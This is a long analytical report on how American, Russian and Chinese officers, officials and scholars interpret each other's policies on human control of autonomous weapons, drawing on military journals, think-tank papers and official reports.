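E. A. Glukhov wrote the article on law, which appeared in the journal's eighth issue of 2022. Glukhov is a colonel of justice, a rank held by Russian military lawyers, and has a postgraduate law degree. CNA's translation does not include his job title.

Glukhov starts with American weapons. In 2016 the press reported on ALPHA, a US Air Force program that beat an experienced pilot in simulated air combat. In 2019 the US Army began work on ATLAS, an assistant for tank crews that finds targets they have missed, judges how dangerous each one is and aims the gun. According to the technical documents Glukhov cites, ATLAS would detect, identify and hit targets at least three times faster than a person. Glukhov does not say whether the crew would still choose the target, which determines whether US policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous.

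Glukhov's discussion of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, comes closest to a judgement on American restraint. Aegis gathers data from ships and aircraft and assigns targets to missile launchers. Glukhov writes that an operator decides whether to fire, but that the crew can also set the system to destroy targets automatically. This is accurate and consistent with US policy, which exempts this kind of supervised ship defence from senior review. Someone who knew only about the automatic setting might conclude that the US Navy had handed the decision to a machine. Glukhov never mentions that Washington made a promise, and so does not accuse it of breaking one.

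Glukhov also describes a proposed American strategy of putting missiles on support ships with no launch crew aboard and having people elsewhere decide whether to fire. This arrangement keeps a person in the loop and falls under the Department of Defense's directive, whose 2023 text covers remotely operated armed platforms. The article again describes the hardware but not the rule that applies to it.

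Glukhov also cites spending as evidence. The Pentagon has about 600 AI projects by Glukhov's count, and spending on them rose from $600 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in the 2021 fiscal year. Glukhov cites an American estimate that China's armed forces spend more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Glukhov concludes that a new round of the arms race has begun, this time in information technology, and that more than 40 countries are developing robots that can fight without people.

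Budgets are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they show that the Pentagon wants AI but not how many decisions it will leave to weapons. Glukhov's own list of military uses includes navigation, demining, logistics and maintenance, none of which requires a machine to choose a target. Glukhov also reports as fact that Turkish Kargu-2 drones tracked and attacked rebels in Libya in 2020 without human intervention. A UN report had suggested this, but Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, notes that it remains unclear whether the drones were operating autonomously.

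Glukhov sorts robots by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which the article calls a Western classification, but does not say which types the Pentagon allows or on what conditions. Glukhov also mentions decades of foreign legal writing on robots, but argues that Russia cannot simply apply it because Russian law, technology, public attitudes and state policy are different. Glukhov also argues that military robots need their own rules, because combat robots exist to do harm, whereas a self-driving car should do as little harm as possible.

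Glukhov's main complaint is that Russia has almost no public rules on how its armed forces may use AI. Its 2019 national AI strategy deals mostly with civil law. The lack of rules affects punishment as well as safety. Under Article 54 of the Russian constitution, nobody can be held responsible for an act that was not an offence at the time, so an officer who misuses an AI weapon may escape punishment because no rule forbade it. The US directive already addresses several of the questions that Glukhov thinks Russian law should settle.

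| Question | What Glukhov wants Russian law to define | What the US directive provides |
|---|---|---|
| When may a machine fire without approval? | The permitted cases, such as a missile or drone approaching a command post; rules for offensive use | Supervised weapons may defend crewed platforms and occupied bases without senior review; most other autonomous weapons need two reviews or a waiver |
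| Which weapons must not have AI? | A list of types whose trigger only a person may pull | No type is banned |
| Can the operator overrule the machine? | Conditions for rejecting its proposal without legal penalty | Controls that trained operators can understand and switch off |
| When must an attack stop? | When the enemy surrenders, or the target is wounded or a non-combatant | When the weapon cannot finish within the intended time and area, unless the operator gives further input |
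| What if the software changes? | Who is liable when a weapon has taught itself new behaviour | New senior reviews if a change takes the weapon beyond what reviewers approved |

Both texts treat missile defence separately because a crew may have only seconds to react. Any military lawyer who studied the problem would probably do the same, so the overlap does not show that Glukhov copied the Americans. Glukhov would go further than the Pentagon by keeping AI out of some weapons altogether. Glukhov also warns against reducing the operator to a Pavlov's dog that presses whatever button the AI recommends. The same worry applies to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not specify how much thought a person must give to a machine's proposal.

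Glukhov writes that neither Russian nor international law requires a person to take part when a robot kills, and he warns against letting these weapons develop in a legal vacuum. Russia's diplomats maintain that existing humanitarian law is enough. The journal therefore published a serving colonel who questioned the official position, for reasons unrelated to trust or distrust of the United States.

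### Generals, scientists and American programmes

V. M. Burenok, a major general in the reserve, published an article on AI in future wars in the journal's April 2021 issue. He was president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and had earlier run the defence ministry's 46th research institute, which studies what weapons Russia should develop and buy. Fink (2021) reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*.

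Burenok names the United States and China as the leaders of a new technological race, but discusses only American programmes. Burenok says the Pentagon's Joint AI Center coordinates work on weapons that can teach themselves and on ways to counter an enemy's autonomous systems, and that the Americans are also applying AI to cyber operations, propaganda and gathering information to discredit foreign governments. Fink's review records no comment by Burenok on American limits, although a writer interested in the centre could have found at least one in Jack Shanahan's 2019 statement on nuclear launch decisions.

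Burenok's article ends by warning that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and rewrite its own algorithms put all of humanity on a risky path. Like most of the PLA writers who defend human control, Burenok reaches this view without drawing on American sources.

Glukhov adopts Burenok's distinction between automation, which follows a fixed program, and AI, which learns and can act outside its original instructions. The US directive does not make this distinction, so a weapon that follows fixed rules can still count as autonomous. Officers who use Burenok's distinction may therefore look for American weapons that learn and overlook simpler ones that the Pentagon already classifies as autonomous. Glukhov does not apply the distinction strictly, since Aegis on its automatic setting is closer to automation than to a machine that rewrites its own program.

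Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov, Major General A. V. Resin and reserve Colonel I. A. Terentiev wrote a broader article on future wars for the journal's sixth issue of 2022. CNA's translation lists their ranks and academic degrees but not their posts. They argue that Western leaders manipulate crises in their own interests while appearing impartial and hiding their part in the fighting. They describe the goal of US foreign policy as "complete domination in the world". When classifying conflicts, they distinguish each side's declared goals from its hidden ones.

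An officer who shares these views would probably distrust any American pledge, including one about autonomous weapons. However, the examples given are Libya, Syria and Venezuela, not weapons policy. The writers do think a state's doctrine is worth reading, because it identifies the enemy the state expects to fight. They would learn little about this from Directive 3000.09, which names no enemy.

The third translated article, on defence against drones, proposes mixed units of air-defence and electronic-warfare troops, which would jam a drone's control and navigation signals and shoot it down if jamming failed. If an American drone needs a person's approval for each attack, that approval depends on the control signal. Russian officers who plan to jam the signal have good reason to expect the Americans to build drones that can attack without it, whatever the Pentagon's policy is today.

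Nadibaidze's survey of Russian official statements, media reports and military journals for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, also found that Russian officials watch the United States closely. She suggests they may see pressure there to reduce the human role in war, and gives the example of a US national commission that in 2021 urged the government to "embrace the AI competition". She also cites a 2021 *Voennaya Mysl* article by S. V. Ionov on how Pentagon leaders view new technology for commanding troops. Because her sources are public, they are better evidence of what Russian officials could conclude from American behaviour than of what they believe in private.

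Moscow has also used US institutions as a model. In 2012 the government set up the Advanced Research Foundation as an equivalent of, or competitor to, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Nadibaidze puts the foundation's 2021 budget at about $63 million. Danilov, Danilova and Dubrovskiy (2026), in their *Comparative Analysis* of how the American and Chinese armed forces use AI, put DARPA's at more than $3 billion a year. Some Russian commentators say that the foundation supports other people's ideas and starts few projects itself. Copying a research agency may help Russia catch up, whereas a review procedure like the Pentagon's would slow its weapons projects.

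### Restraint as academics describe it

Danilov and two colleagues make the clearest Russian case that American policy is restrained. They compare American and Chinese doctrines, military organisations and weapons projects, and conclude that American military doctrine excludes full autonomy in weapons so that people remain responsible for key decisions. They expect China to seek more automation in command, especially if war moves faster than people can think. All three work at RUDN University in Moscow, and none is a serving officer. Dubrovskiy, a postgraduate student, designed the study and wrote the text, and the other two checked the data.

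Danilov and colleagues' statement about doctrine overstates US policy. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon does not require a human in the loop. Danilov and colleagues give no source for their statement and do not cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

Their wording may reflect a translation problem. The Russian text says that people must always remain "в курсе событий", which means "informed about events" and looks like a translation of "in the loop". In everyday English, someone "in the loop" is kept informed, but in weapons policy the term refers to approving attacks. A Russian officer who took the sentence literally would believe that the United States requires people to know about attacks but not to authorise them.

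Americans have made the same mistake about the policy itself. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that a person had to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and replies that no such rule exists. Danilov and colleagues draw heavily on American reports and could have picked up the error there, so their mistake is weak evidence that Russian writers are especially trusting of the Pentagon.

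The study also notes that the United States has not announced any tests of lethal autonomous weapons that use AI. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the Pentagon is required to disclose little and, as the study warns, open sources miss much military work. The study finds no reassurance in US doctrine either. It predicts that, because no international rules govern military AI, the security dilemma will probably drive both countries to expand theirs, and that incidents involving autonomous weapons may follow.

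*Военный искусственный интеллект* (Military Artificial Intelligence), a slide presentation by Kozyulin (2026), chief researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gives little space to US policy texts. It lists Directive 3000.09 among national and international initiatives without describing it, and briefly summarises the US Political Declaration as non-binding "soft law". Many slides cover American weapons, contracts and budgets. Kozyulin calculates that US spending on military research and development rose by 129% between 2010 and 2024, from $63.3 billion to $145 billion, while the whole defence budget rose by 26%. He concludes that people's role on the battlefield is steadily shrinking.

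### Agreement with Washington in Geneva

Russian writers find common ground with the United States in the CCW expert group's talks. Kozyulin cites papers from both delegations to argue that autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law better than people can. The American paper, from August 2018, lists ways new technology could reduce the risk to civilians, help investigate incidents and locate unexploded ordnance. The Russian paper, from March 2019, adds that machines would avoid errors caused by an operator's physical or mental state, or by moral and religious attitudes.

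*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), from the Russian arms control think tank PIR Center, gives the fullest version of the legal argument. It argues that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, and that principles of humanity are a standard for judging people, not machines. It also argues that a new ban would need clear evidence that a weapon could never be used lawfully, and it finds no such evidence for autonomous weapons.

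The last step is the weakest, because the chapter also reports the argument that true lethal autonomous weapons do not yet exist, in which case there can be no battlefield evidence about them. Supporters of a treaty want to act before the harm occurs, so requiring such evidence rules out their approach from the start. Russian officials have also been inconsistent about whether these weapons exist. Nadibaidze contrasts Russia's description of them at the UN as future technology with a 2021 statement by Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight autonomously.

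A PIR Center chapter groups the United States with Russia, China and India on two points. All four want each state to choose its own forms of human control, and experts from all four see no need for a special mandatory system of legal reviews for autonomous weapons. The US and Russian governments both call existing law sufficient, but the law they mean differs slightly because Russia relies on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has never ratified. The chapter urges states outside the protocol to join.

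The agreement could mean that Russian experts trust the Pentagon to limit itself, or only that neither government wants a treaty. Experts who trusted the Pentagon could cite Directive 3000.09 as proof that national rules work and a treaty is unnecessary. PIR Center instead bases its argument on treaty law, and Kozyulin mentions the directive without using it as support.

Kozyulin thinks a ban is impossible because of a lack of confidence between states, the impossibility of verification, limited radio links and electronic warfare. These are also reasons to distrust US policy. If Russian inspectors could not verify compliance with a treaty, they could not do so for an internal Pentagon directive either. Russia is officially suspicious of American talk about "responsible" military AI, and Moscow can accept Washington's view of the law and still doubt its motives. Kozyulin appears to accept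 the American claim that precise weapons can spare civilians, but this reflects confidence in the technology rather than trust that the Pentagon will restrain itself.

Shared interest explains the pattern better. According to the International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the United States, Russia and China have resisted a binding treaty since talks began in 2014, as have seven other states that invest heavily in military AI. The seven include Iran and Israel, whose shared position clearly does not come from mutual trust.

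## How US officials and analysts read Chinese and Russian policy

American analysts have examined the wording of China's proposed limits closely, while few Chinese or Russian officers have done the same with the Pentagon's directive. The American analysts mostly doubt that China's limits restrain anyone. Elsa Kania argued in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that Beijing keeps its position vague so that it can back a ban and still build the weapons. Senior US officials and advisers tend to treat Chinese and Russian promises as cover for weapons programmes. Some specialists think officers in both countries do want people in charge, mainly because the officers distrust the machines.

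### Restraint as cover

The strongest reason to doubt China's support for a ban is its own definition of the weapons to be banned. In the CCW expert group, China has proposed to ban only weapons that combine five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon and that it kills regardless of target. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper, Kania (2020) observed that no military appears to want a weapon its own operators cannot stop. She added that an enemy could manipulate what a weapon learns if the weapon keeps learning in battle, which is the fifth feature. Chinese commanders therefore have good reasons to avoid such weapons even without a treaty.

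The PLA's own definition is very different. Since 2011 its official dictionary has defined an "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that can distinguish targets does not kill indiscriminately, so it would normally fall outside the proposed ban. Beijing could therefore ask the world to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons without giving up what its officers call AI weapons. Kania cautioned that the entry was already old in 2018 and that Chinese military thinking had moved on.

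In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to DoD Directive 3000.09 and no public PLA policy on testing. Without published rules, foreign governments have nothing to check, though China may have internal rules that outsiders have never seen.

Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, made the best-known official charge against China on 5 November 2019. He told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that Congress had set up, that the Chinese government was exporting advanced military drones to the Middle East. He said Chinese manufacturers were "selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes (Pentagon transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*).

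News coverage made the charge stronger. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) merged the two sentences and reported that China was exporting drones with advertised lethal autonomy to the Middle East. Its example was the Blowfish A3, a helicopter drone from the Chinese company Ziyan that Esper had not named in the speech. FlightGlobal's *DOD warns China exporting killer autonomous drones* reported a warning from him that China has no military ethical guidelines to restrict AI in combat. The prepared speech contains no such statement. Its phrase "China's unethical use of AI" appears in a passage about surveillance and the repression of more than a million Uyghurs.

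Despite its headline, Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) also noted that Esper had stressed the word "advertised" in his speech, and took this as a sign that he doubted the makers' claims. The article added that it is much easier to build a weapon that fires at any warm object of human size than one that tells a fighter from a civilian, and that a drone that never asks for approval needs no secure long-range radio link. A government that cared little about civilian deaths could therefore field autonomous weapons sooner. This shows why carelessness would be dangerous, but it is true of any government and so is not evidence that China is careless.

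Esper also made US policy sound stricter than it is. He described an AI that would scan the horizon for a tank crew and aim the gun, after which "the man in the loop" would decide whether to fire. Some US weapons work this way, but the Pentagon's directive does not require it. He said Moscow had made its intentions clear by describing AI as the key to supremacy on the world stage. He also recalled a 2014 attack in which Russian drones, cyberattacks and artillery killed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and destroyed most of their armoured vehicles within minutes. His prepared speech did not mention Moscow's stated position on human control.

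The commission used distrust of rivals to argue for American programmes. In an interim report that same month, it urged the military not to let debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development", according to Breaking Defense (2019). It wanted the United States to study autonomous operations "in light of the choices being made by our strategic competitors".

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, judged the Pentagon's procedures for designing and using autonomous weapons responsibly to be adequate, but found "little evidence" that US competitors had equally rigorous ones. It opposed a global ban. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes the commission's argument that a treaty would deprive the United States of useful weapons and leave its adversaries unaffected, because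 Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones".

"Little evidence" is a weaker claim than "empty." The lack of published procedures gives Washington no grounds for confidence, but calling a future commitment empty also requires predicting how Moscow and Beijing would behave under a hypothetical treaty.

NSCAI was more hopeful about nuclear weapons. It recommended that Washington press Russia and China to declare that only people will authorise a nuclear strike. It admitted that nobody could verify such declarations, but thought they could still be stabilising, because a country has less incentive to automate its own nuclear command if it is confident that its rivals have not automated theirs.

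Neither promise could be verified, and the chapter does not reconcile its hope for one with its dismissal of the other. One possible difference is that no government gains from a machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake, while autonomous weapons may help a government win battles. NSCAI noted, however, that leaders who trust machines more than officers to carry out a launch order may want automation anyway, and a political agreement would probably not change their minds.

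The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military accuse Beijing of less and concentrate on programmes, much as PLA writers do when they discuss the United States. In the 2023 edition, the Pentagon wrote that the PLA was pursuing greater autonomy in the air, on the surface and under water for purposes that included swarm attacks, as quoted in Stokes's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). The 2024 edition described work on human-machine collaboration and a goal of "algorithmic" warfare by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

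The newest edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) casts doubt on the advertisements that had worried Esper. According to the report, uncrewed systems that Chinese makers advertised as using AI "generally still require human operators" to program fixed targets in advance, fly the craft remotely or provide other extensive inputs. The report describes the AI features shown at the 2024 Zhuhai air show as either aspirational or modest. Under US definitions, a drone sent to a fixed target that a person chose is semi-autonomous at most.

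The finding describes China's abilities in 2024 but not its intentions, since a drone may need an operator because its software is poor rather than because China has chosen restraint.

In the same report, the Pentagon's analysts suggest that China's concern for its reputation can limit what it does. China has not destroyed a satellite in a missile test since 2007, and the Pentagon thinks China probably wants to avoid a backlash and keep its image as a responsible space power. The Pentagon still expects China to develop more anti-satellite missiles. If China behaved the same way with autonomous weapons, it would avoid conspicuous tests or attacks while continuing development. This version of the cover reading is more plausible than the claim that every Chinese promise is empty, because it allows a promise made for show to have some effect.

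### Bendett on Russia, and the evidence from Ukraine

Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robotics at CNA, found Russian statements closer to American ones than US officials suggested. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he told Breaking Defense for *Inside Russia's Robot Army* that the Russian defence ministry's statements "point to a US-like approach with a human firmly in the loop". The ministry reasoned that a robot cannot match human judgement because it cannot reproduce a soldier's experience.

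Bendett described similar caution about systems that must react quickly. Russia had tested AI that combined data from long-range radars, ships and air defence batteries, and wanted to use AI in radars that warn of nuclear attack. People would still make the decisions, because the Russians feared that a machine working only from "dry facts" might launch weapons by itself.

These reasons make the statements easier to believe than a purely moral pledge, because an officer who expects a machine to misread a radar picture has a selfish motive for keeping a person in charge. Bendett also compared the claims with the equipment. Promoters of the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, routinely said it could drive itself to a target chosen by a person and destroy it, but in all the public test data an operator was steering it by remote control.

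Bendett heard officials at Russia's defense ministry and its institutes describe full autonomy as almost inevitable, though he thought the technology did not yet allow it. If reports that Russia's V2U munition can attack without an operator are correct, the ministry's earlier insistence on a human decision reflected the limits of the technology at the time rather than a lasting rule.

Taken literally, the Russian statements also promised more than US policy does, because the Pentagon does not require a human in the loop.

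Analysts have since been able to compare Russia's statements with some of its conduct in the war in Ukraine. In April 2026 Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, wrote about the war for the Lieber Institute's series on autonomous weapons. He examined Russia's claims in Geneva that autonomous weapons can spare civilians and that the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off counts as human control.

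Mako's test case is a drone that the pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, which Russian forces have used since mid-2025. Ukrainian troops cannot jam the cable, so throughout the flight the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack. Russia says this kind of control ensures accountability, but Russian crews have used these drones to hunt civilians, a practice known as the "human safari".

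Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024. The article gives no source for these figures, although it cites UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations for the broader pattern of deliberate attacks. The figures do not separate drones that used AI from those a pilot steered by video.

Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted and semi-autonomous weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with humanitarian law than to strengthen it. The fibre-optic example supports a different point, that a person's control over a drone protects civilians only if that person wants to spare them. It does not show that Russia lied about keeping people in control, because in Mako's account human commanders still make the final decision to attack, as Moscow says they should.

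Russia's argument is also weak because its army could follow every control method on its list and still attack civilians, if operators with a live picture and a working abort switch choose to. The list therefore cannot reassure anyone about Russia's use of force. Mako judges Ukraine's use of AI to be more restrained, but gives no comparable casualty figures.

### Chinese officers and the fear of losing control

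American specialists on China have found a similar self-interested caution in the PLA. Bresnick noted that Chinese experts' worries about untrustworthy AI contradict some American accounts of what the Chinese military thinks. In early 2025 The Star reported on a Chinese military article that said AI could not replace human decisions on the battlefield. The article added that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to an operator, so that someone is accountable.

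Kania attributed this caution to the PLA's command culture, which favours centralised control and hesitates to give junior people much freedom to act, let alone machines. The PLA is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, with a duty to keep the party in power. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the party. If the government won't tolerate disloyalty from a chatbot, it probably won't welcome unpredictable behaviour from an armed machine either.

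Stokes, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, testified to a commission that advises Congress on China. Stokes expected Chinese leaders to hesitate before using AI for strategic or political decisions in the near and medium term, because they insist on tight political control, especially over nuclear weapons, and because the technology was immature.

This explanation does not require trusting anything Beijing publishes. Its weakness is that a party afraid of disobedience may come to prefer machines to people. The U.S. Department of Defense reported in 2025 that corruption inquiries had reached a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, and had reduced the leadership's confidence in its senior officers. Leaders who distrust their generals might keep more decisions for themselves and also buy weapons that carry out orders without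 relying on a long chain of officers.

Kania thought that even if the PLA one day trusted AI more than people, it would still worry about unpredictable machines. She also thought the PLA seemed less instinctively opposed to having people supervise weapons "on the loop" instead of approving each attack, though she expected reliable control to remain a priority. Fear of losing control is therefore a good reason to expect Chinese leaders to keep nuclear launch under human control, but a much weaker reason to expect them to forbid a drone from searching an area of sea and sinking the warships it finds.

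### Kania and ambiguity by design

Kania's 2018 article started from two Chinese announcements made on 13 April that year. China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, reported that the delegation had "stressed" that the ban was "limited to use only".

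A ban on use alone would let a state design, build and store autonomous weapons, and keep them ready in case it changed its mind. Kania concluded that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building them.

Kania also compared the papers China submitted to the expert group. In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper did not repeat that support, introduced the five features and opposed any prejudged outcome that might hold back AI. A few days later the Chinese delegation called for a ban. She described this as "strategic ambiguity" and a preference for keeping options open.

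Kania suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that China may support a ban as a form of what the PLA calls legal warfare (法律战), the use of law to restrict or discredit an opponent while escaping restriction oneself. In her reading, support for a ban puts pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. China had already condemned American "cyber hegemonism" while developing its own offensive cyber forces. However, Kania also cited Iain Johnston's finding that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that limited its own forces.

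Much of Kania's account still fits in 2026. In October 2019, as she noted in her later paper, China told the UN that a binding instrument was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". In 2022 it again proposed the blinding-laser protocol as a model. That protocol bans the use and transfer of such lasers but not their development, so the model preserves the gap that Kania had noticed. The military AI passage in China's November 2025 white paper omits the call for a ban. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote instead of a "people-centered approach", which excludes no particular weapon.

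China clarified in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons must always remain under human control, but left the practical measures to each state. In February 2024 Stokes still called China's official policy ambiguous and thought it left the country free to field lethal autonomous weapons once the technology matured.

Development has continued as Kania expected. Stokes cited a CSET study of 343 PLA equipment contracts that found investment in autonomous vehicles, automated target recognition and other areas. China is also developing the FH-97A, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside a crewed one.

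The public evidence is also consistent with Kania's prediction that the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Stokes saw no Chinese lethal system with meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in early 2024, and the Pentagon's latest report describes systems that still depend on operators. Both accounts cover equipment from 2024 or earlier, so neither shows what the PLA has fielded since.

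It is harder to establish whether Beijing planned the ambiguity. Kania allowed that China's diplomats and its military may take different approaches, which could produce the same contradictions without a plan. The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, so vague wording is not proof of bad faith. American planners can act on Kania's account without settling the question, because a text that permits development gives them no reason to assume that China has stopped it.

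### How the three countries' readers compare

Critics in the three countries make several of the same accusations. Kania suspects China of legal warfare, while Zhu and Su accuse Washington of using a "responsible AI" image to win "discourse power". Both describe a rival that promotes rules to constrain or embarrass others, and Russia's government says much the same about Western standards of "responsible" use. The wording is also similar. The 2019 headline about Esper's speech referred to Chinese AI "without limits", and in March 2026 Jiang, a Chinese spokesman, condemned "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" (China Daily, 2026).

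| Charge | American and allied readers | Chinese readers | Russian readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's rules serve its image or influence | Kania, on China's support for a ban | Zhu and Su, on "responsible AI" | Russia's government, on "responsible" use |
| The rival wants military dominance | Esper, on China's plan to leapfrog US technology | Jiang, on "absolute military dominance" | The generals in *Voennaya Mysl*, on US foreign policy |
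| Human control has not protected civilians | Mako, on Russian drones in Ukraine | Chen and Li, on US drone strikes | Not raised by the writers discussed |
| The rival has published no adequate procedures | NSCAI, on US competitors; Kania, on the PLA | Not raised; Qi praises the US procedures | Not raised against the United States |
| The rival's definition is too narrow to restrain it | Kania, on the five features | Not raised | Not raised |

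The complaint about civilians is the easiest for one country to make about another. Mako and the two PLA Daily writers describe different wars, but in both, people chose the targets and civilians died. Neither accusation is about autonomy, so a promise of human control would not address it, even if the rival kept the promise.

Only the US side accuses the other of lacking procedures, because the Pentagon has published its directive and the PLA has published nothing equivalent. The Chinese and Russian writers discussed here don't criticize the directive's undefined standard, its exemptions or its wartime waiver, though they could, much as Kania criticizes the five features.

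Americans also object to the kind of government that would own the weapons. Esper asked whether "authoritarian governments" would dominate AI, and in the same speech he described Chinese drones and surveillance. Chinese and Russian critics object mainly to American power. Xiao writes about hegemony and the Russian generals write about world domination, and neither complaint depends on how the United States is governed.

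Readers who give the other side some credit find different evidence convincing. Qi and the Moscow academics point to American rules and doctrine. Bendett and Kania give little weight to official pledges and look instead at what Russian and Chinese officers fear, such as a faulty warning system or a machine that does not follow the party's orders. Glukhov, a Russian officer, agreed with the American commission on one point when he complained in the Russian defence ministry's journal that Russia had almost no public rules on how its forces may use AI.

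## How far the readings can be trusted

Outsiders learn how the American, Chinese and Russian militaries read each other almost entirely from published speeches, articles and reports. These can mislead because an author may not speak for the military, or may speak for it but have misunderstood the other side's rules.

### What each kind of source can show

Specialists on China rank sources by how official they are. In The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* (2019), Joel Wuthnow put party documents and leaders' speeches at the top. Texts such as certain People's Daily editorials published under coded pen names come next. Books and articles by academics and think-tank experts, some of whom are well informed and others "merely prolific", rank lowest. The table extends this ranking to military sources in all three countries, with the most official first.

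| Source | Main audience | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and party documents | Officials and the public at home | Priorities and timetables | Vague; serves domestic politics |
| Doctrine, textbooks and internal orders | Officers who must learn or obey them | How the military expects its people to act | Often old or secret |
| Ministry spokesmen and diplomatic papers | Foreign governments and journalists | The position a state wants others to hear | Costs little to say |
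| Military newspapers | Serving personnel and the public | Themes the leadership wants aired | Publicity role; political jargon |
| Military and defence-industry journals | Other specialists | Doubts, disputes and technical limits | Authors may lack access or influence |
| Civilian scholars | Academics, officials and sometimes foreigners | Arguments open to policymakers | May not know what officers think |

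Official statements can be authoritative but vague. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the party congress that China's armed forces should be "world-class" by the middle of the century. Wuthnow notes that this could mean having the best weapons, beating the United States in a regional war or operating across the globe, and that even senior officials may not know which. Readers can learn from such a speech that AI has become a priority, but not how long a drone may search for targets without human supervision.

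Doctrine would show more, because it teaches officers how to fight. But the only authoritative Chinese textbook on military campaigns dates from 2006, six years before the Pentagon first issued DoD Directive 3000.09, according to *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026). Morris considers the 2013 edition of another textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, the most authoritative guide to Chinese strategy, but it came out only a year after the directive. The 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier ones. China's top military body issued new guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but has not released the full text. Foreigners therefore cannot consult the documents most likely to show whether Chinese commanders plan on American restraint.

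Ministry spokesmen have authority but speak largely to influence their audience. The Chinese defence ministry's website grew out of an online network affiliated with the PLA Daily, according to Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025). In 2009 an article based on an interview with one of that network's editors described how foreign militaries use their websites to raise morale, win public support and recruit. The ministry's reference to *The Terminator* in March 2026 showed how Beijing wants American military AI to look, which may be quite different from what PLA planners expect.

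Much of the evidence on how Chinese officers think about human control comes from the PLA Daily. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026) describes the newspaper as part of the military system, responsible for publicity and "opinion guidance", with staff who depend on that system for promotion. An article defending human control therefore shows that the editors found the view acceptable, but not that the PLA has adopted it. The newspaper has also printed predictions that humans will no longer be in the loop. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded in 2021 that the PLA had not yet reached an official consensus on the basic nature of AI, which would explain why both views appear.

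It is harder to tell how far Russian journals reflect official policy. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Chinese and Russian military writing from 2014 to 2024. It finds that Chinese authors use a concept, the "form of warfare" (战争形态), whose content the PLA and party leadership define. Russian authors use more varied and contested terms, and their debates do not entirely match the defence ministry's planning. In the 2010s many Russian theorists argued that superiority in information would decide future wars, while the ministry kept preparing for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. The army then fought a long conventional war in Ukraine that contradicted much of the theory.

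Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* credits theorists with more influence, arguing that Russian leaders link analyses of future war to what they buy and how they organise their forces. Both accounts may be partly right, since theory can shape a weapons budget without predicting how an army will fight. Colonel Glukhov's 2022 article in *Voennaya Mysl* therefore shows that a serving officer could publicly ask for rules on military AI, but it is weak evidence that the ministry wanted them.

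How an American reads Russian policy can also depend on the sources used. According to Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Russian public statements present AI as a tool that collects and analyses data for a person's final decision, while Russian military thought points to a larger role for AI. An American who reads only the public statements will therefore find Russia more cautious than one who reads only the military theorists.

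### The case for reading engineers and junior officers

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a CSET paper, raises the usual objection that official texts may not reflect what a government intends, and adds that strategic plans are poor indicators of how AI development goes in practice. CSET's researchers instead read 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities.

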